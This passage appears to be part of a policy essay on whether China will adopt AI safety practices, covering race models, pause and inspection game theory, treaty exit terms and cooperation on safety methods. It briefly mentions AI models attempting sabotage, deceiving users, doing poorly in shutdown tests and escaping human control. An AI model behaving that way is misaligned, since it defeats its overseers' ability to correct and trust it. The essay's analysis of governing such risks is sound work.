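Concern for its status was one reason China followed France into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Status pressure works only if a state's peers already comply. American system cards give Chinese developers a standard to match, but China has no reason to be embarrassed about refusing a capability limit that the United States also refuses.

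China began to fear imitators of its AI unusually early, while its models still trailed American ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials discussed tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. They did so in July 2026, about eighteen months after DeepSeek released R1. Laws against theft mainly protect developers, and help the public only by keeping dangerous models away from thieves.

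### What each view predicts for five safety practices

| Practice | Effect on the developer | If states need something to protect | If refusal has to be costly | If leaders resist restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Protects | Early, once models are worth stealing | When customers or regulators demand it | Leaders welcome it |
| Testing and disclosure | Mostly restrains | Testing as models become dangerous, disclosure later | When market access depends on it | Leaders accept cheap tests and guard their methods |
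| Incident reporting | Restrains slightly | Late, because reports embarrass the company | Soon after a deadline with penalties | Leaders accept it while it costs little |
| Limits on open-weight release | Protects closed developers, restrains open ones | When the best models are worth charging for | When foreign markets or Beijing demand it | Closed leaders favour them, open followers resist |
| Limits on capability | Restrains | Only if the developer fears its own model | Only for a very large threat or offer | Resistance grows as a follower catches up |

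Weight security is little help in deciding which view is right, because all three predict that a strong developer will want it, but it is still worth having. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a tabletop game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or technical secrets was among the most common events. Players risk nothing real, so this is weak evidence of how often governments would steal, but it suggests that people in a race think of theft quickly.

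Testing has already changed faster than most of the table suggests. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that Chinese developers acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them. Within about a year, outsiders had assessed models from Tencent and DeepSeek for severe risks, though two companies are too few to establish a norm.

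Releasing open weights is the hardest practice to classify. A developer gains little from securing weights after releasing them, because anyone can already download them. It may also depend on free downloads to attract users. In The Straits Times, Thorbecke notes that start-ups and research institutions around the world now rely on Chinese open models, which gives Beijing influence that it would lose by closing them.

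*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance support for open source against concerns about risk and control. Some observers took Xi's call to encourage open source, in a July 2026 speech, as a decision to keep Chinese models open, but Webster points out that the next part of the speech was about risk and control. DeepSeek has taken a similar position. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the company defends open weights partly because outsiders can inspect how the models behave, but it will now decide model by model whether to release them.

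If China accepted a burdensome limit on AI capability soon after its developers had caught up, and without a large concession from the United States, that would be strong evidence against the view that leading states resist restraint.

### Where the comparison with copying breaks down

An American publisher that reprinted Dickens without paying him deprived him of income but put itself in no danger. An unsafe AI model may harm its developer and the developer's country. Unlike with copyright, a state therefore has a reason to adopt AI safety rules for its own protection, even while it trails and faces no foreign pressure.

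That reason may be weaker than it looks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would hurt every player. In the model, players race however large the catastrophe is. A possible explanation is that a country that expects its rival to race anyway will suffer the catastrophe whether or not it holds back. The harm would affect the country's decision if it thought its own restraint would make a catastrophe less likely, for example because two reckless developers are more dangerous than one.

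Safety knowledge also differs from a patented invention. A drug company loses sales if it gives away a formula, but an AI developer that explains how to detect a model's attempts at sabotage can keep using the method, and it benefits if its competitors become safer. The leader in AI safety may therefore want followers to copy its methods, at least when they don't also make models more capable.

Delay is also much more dangerous in AI. Congress didn't give foreign authors copyright protection until 1891, but the main harm was lost income, and later authors could earn American royalties. A rule on open weights can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and no rule would help after people had permanently lost control of an AI system. A theory could correctly predict China's eventual behaviour and still be a poor guide to policy if China changed a few years too late.

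### Why catching up can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the incentive to cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

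A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as the first value is no higher than the second, so the leader can choose safety of up to

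**s = Δ / e**

with a maximum of 1.

For example, suppose an American developer has a capability of 1.0, a Chinese developer has 0.8, and enmity is 0.5 on both sides. The American developer chooses a safety level of 0.4, which is the capability gap of 0.2 divided by the enmity of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. The Chinese developer could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but that would be worth no more to it than letting the American developer win, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.

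If the Chinese developer then halves the gap to 0.1, the American developer cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent, even though nobody's values have changed. If the two governments also reduced enmity to 0.2, safety would be 0.5 and the risk 50 percent. In this model, catching up makes the race more dangerous unless relations also improve.

More teams usually increase the danger too, and so does information about capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. By the model's formulas, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and about 42 percent if both know everything. Knowing that a rival is close gives the leader a reason to hurry. Disclosure rules could therefore backfire if they revealed how capable an AI system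 was but not how safe.

The model simplifies by assuming that teams choose their safety level only once and that safety always reduces speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that it also implies a disaster affects all developers equally. If most of the victims would be foreigners, a developer might take more risk than the model predicts. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) uses a more flexible model, in which the trailing player may overtake the leader. Players can also wait until they understand the technology better, or use a weaker version that they understand well. Using a weaker version resembles Moonshot's decision to release an AI model with less hacking skill.

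### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a different model to estimate how long two rival countries could maintain a joint pause in AI development. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. About 81 percent of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from them as the gap closes. So if the leader stopped alone, the follower would take twelve months to catch up instead of six.

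Without inspections, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both continue. If one secretly continues while the other pauses, the one that continues gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Each country therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does.

Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat even if they miss most violations. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get a payoff of 1.0. With a 32 percent chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

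Secret programmes get harder to catch in time as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. A secret programme that began on the first day would take 12 months to overtake the leader's frozen model, but one that began two years later would take only 5.7 months. Inspectors would have less time to find it, so the two countries would have to pay for more inspections. After month 18.9, those inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to them. If inspections cost half as much, this happens after month 31.8 instead.

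In Gan's baseline, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. An agreement could require the follower to match the leader's safety research, with inspectors checking compliance. This makes cooperation more valuable to both countries and extends the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Matching matters even more in a version where AI progresses more slowly. In that version, a three-year joint pause leaves a 10.3 percent risk of catastrophe, of which 8.9 points come from the follower's programme. Matching safety research reduces the total risk to 1.5 percent.

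Gan's model also gives little reason to wait for China to catch up. A follower that had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind would need only 4.4 months to overtake a paused leader. At the baseline cost of inspections, the agreement could never start.

This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask how far behind Chinese models would be if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and what comes from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips and distillation. They give distillation particular attention because it may contribute a lot and be relatively easy to stop. In Gan's model, halving the spread of ideas from the leader delays the follower's catching up by almost three months. But Beijing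 would have the same reason to distrust such measures as it had to distrust Amodei's plan.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The baseline also assumes that the first country to complete the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other's programme, and this assumption has an even larger effect. Under it, a two-year joint pause leaves a 7 percent risk of catastrophe, but the risk is 79 percent if the follower's programme continues to the end.

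### How an agreement would end

Governments are more likely to accept a limit if they know how to get out of it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among China and the NATO countries to cap the computing power used to train a model. Finke looked at earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that listed conditions for ending the treaty once it had succeeded. Their exit terms mostly covered members that wanted to leave early.

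Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap that would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, for example if a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far.

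Four months' notice of withdrawal is short by historical standards. The first START treaty required six months, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. A short notice period makes a treaty easier to join but gives the other members less time to respond when one leaves. States do use withdrawal clauses, as the United States did in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

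Finke's five-year term is more than three times the longest pause possible in Gan's baseline. The two proposals differ, since developers under a cap on training could still improve their algorithms and data. But members could stockpile chips under either agreement, and a member that wanted to leave could use them as soon as its four months' notice ended. A long agreement would probably need limits on the chips themselves, or inspections that became more frequent each year.

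### Tying market access to tests

A government can make outside testing a condition of sale without waiting for a treaty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that governments start by requiring AI companies that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurers might then require an independent audit before offering cover. According to the paper, government purchasing rules probably won't be enough, however strict they are. A direct legal requirement would reach companies that don't want public contracts, but could burden them without making their models much safer.

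*Frontier AI Auditing* also identifies China as the most notable country that builds many frontier systems but lags in independent assessment. American public contracts would do little to change this, because Chinese developers are unlikely to win them. European rules offer more leverage, and DeepSeek already seems to be preparing for them. But Chinese developers have a large home market, so they could give up European customers more easily than South Korea could give up American ones.

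Under mutual recognition, each government would accept test results from evaluators that the other had approved, so a Chinese developer could test its model once, at home, and then sell it in Europe. This would raise T in the inequality H + T > F by making foreign sales easier, and it would also reduce the cost of complying.

The governments would first need comparable tests, and there has been some progress. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses some of the same evaluation methods as American and British testers, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI.

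Each government would also have to believe that the other's evaluators were willing to fail a leading company from their own country. Concordia published DeepSeek's poor results in shutdown tests, which should make it more credible. The European Union might therefore begin by accepting specific evaluators for specific tests. The United States would find this harder while its developers have no common standard for audits.

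### Sharing safety methods with a rival

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) think this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from avoiding an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

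Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied when countries share nuclear safety technology with their rivals. He argues that this depends heavily on how complex the technology is. An engineer can copy a simple device from a general description, but a complex one requires experts from both countries to work together, which they are unlikely to do without established ties.

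Some AI safety methods are easier to share than others. An American developer could easily give a Chinese one a checklist for reporting incidents. But teaching that developer to train a model that doesn't deceive its users might mean sharing code, data and years of experience, which could also improve the Chinese model in other ways. Bucknall and colleagues point out that training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made models perform better.

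Other kinds of cooperation carry different risks. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers may reveal sensitive information, and a hostile partner could hide a back door in jointly built software. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and verification research may be the most suitable areas for cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether and instead discuss risk management and incident reporting. Verification research is also attractive because cheaper inspections prolonged a pause more than anything else Gan tried.

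The ties that Ding's argument depends on are weak. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing ten years ago, but NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that rivalry has since derailed official cooperation there. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Similar unofficial meetings on AI would cost little, and one reason to hold them before either government needs them is that they might take years to become useful.

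China's record in other industries suggests it could make good use of shared methods. Schmidt Sciences, which supports Ding's research, quotes Ding on China's "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. China doesn't dominate the market for airliners, so a technological lead can't explain its record in aviation. But airlines and reactor operators have had decades to learn from accidents, and everyone can recognise a plane crash. An unsafe AI model may be much harder to notice before it does serious damage.

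Sharing better safety methods for free also doesn't give developers a reason to use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports sharing safety information even among competitors, but concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The developers involved may have lacked the incentive to use those methods.
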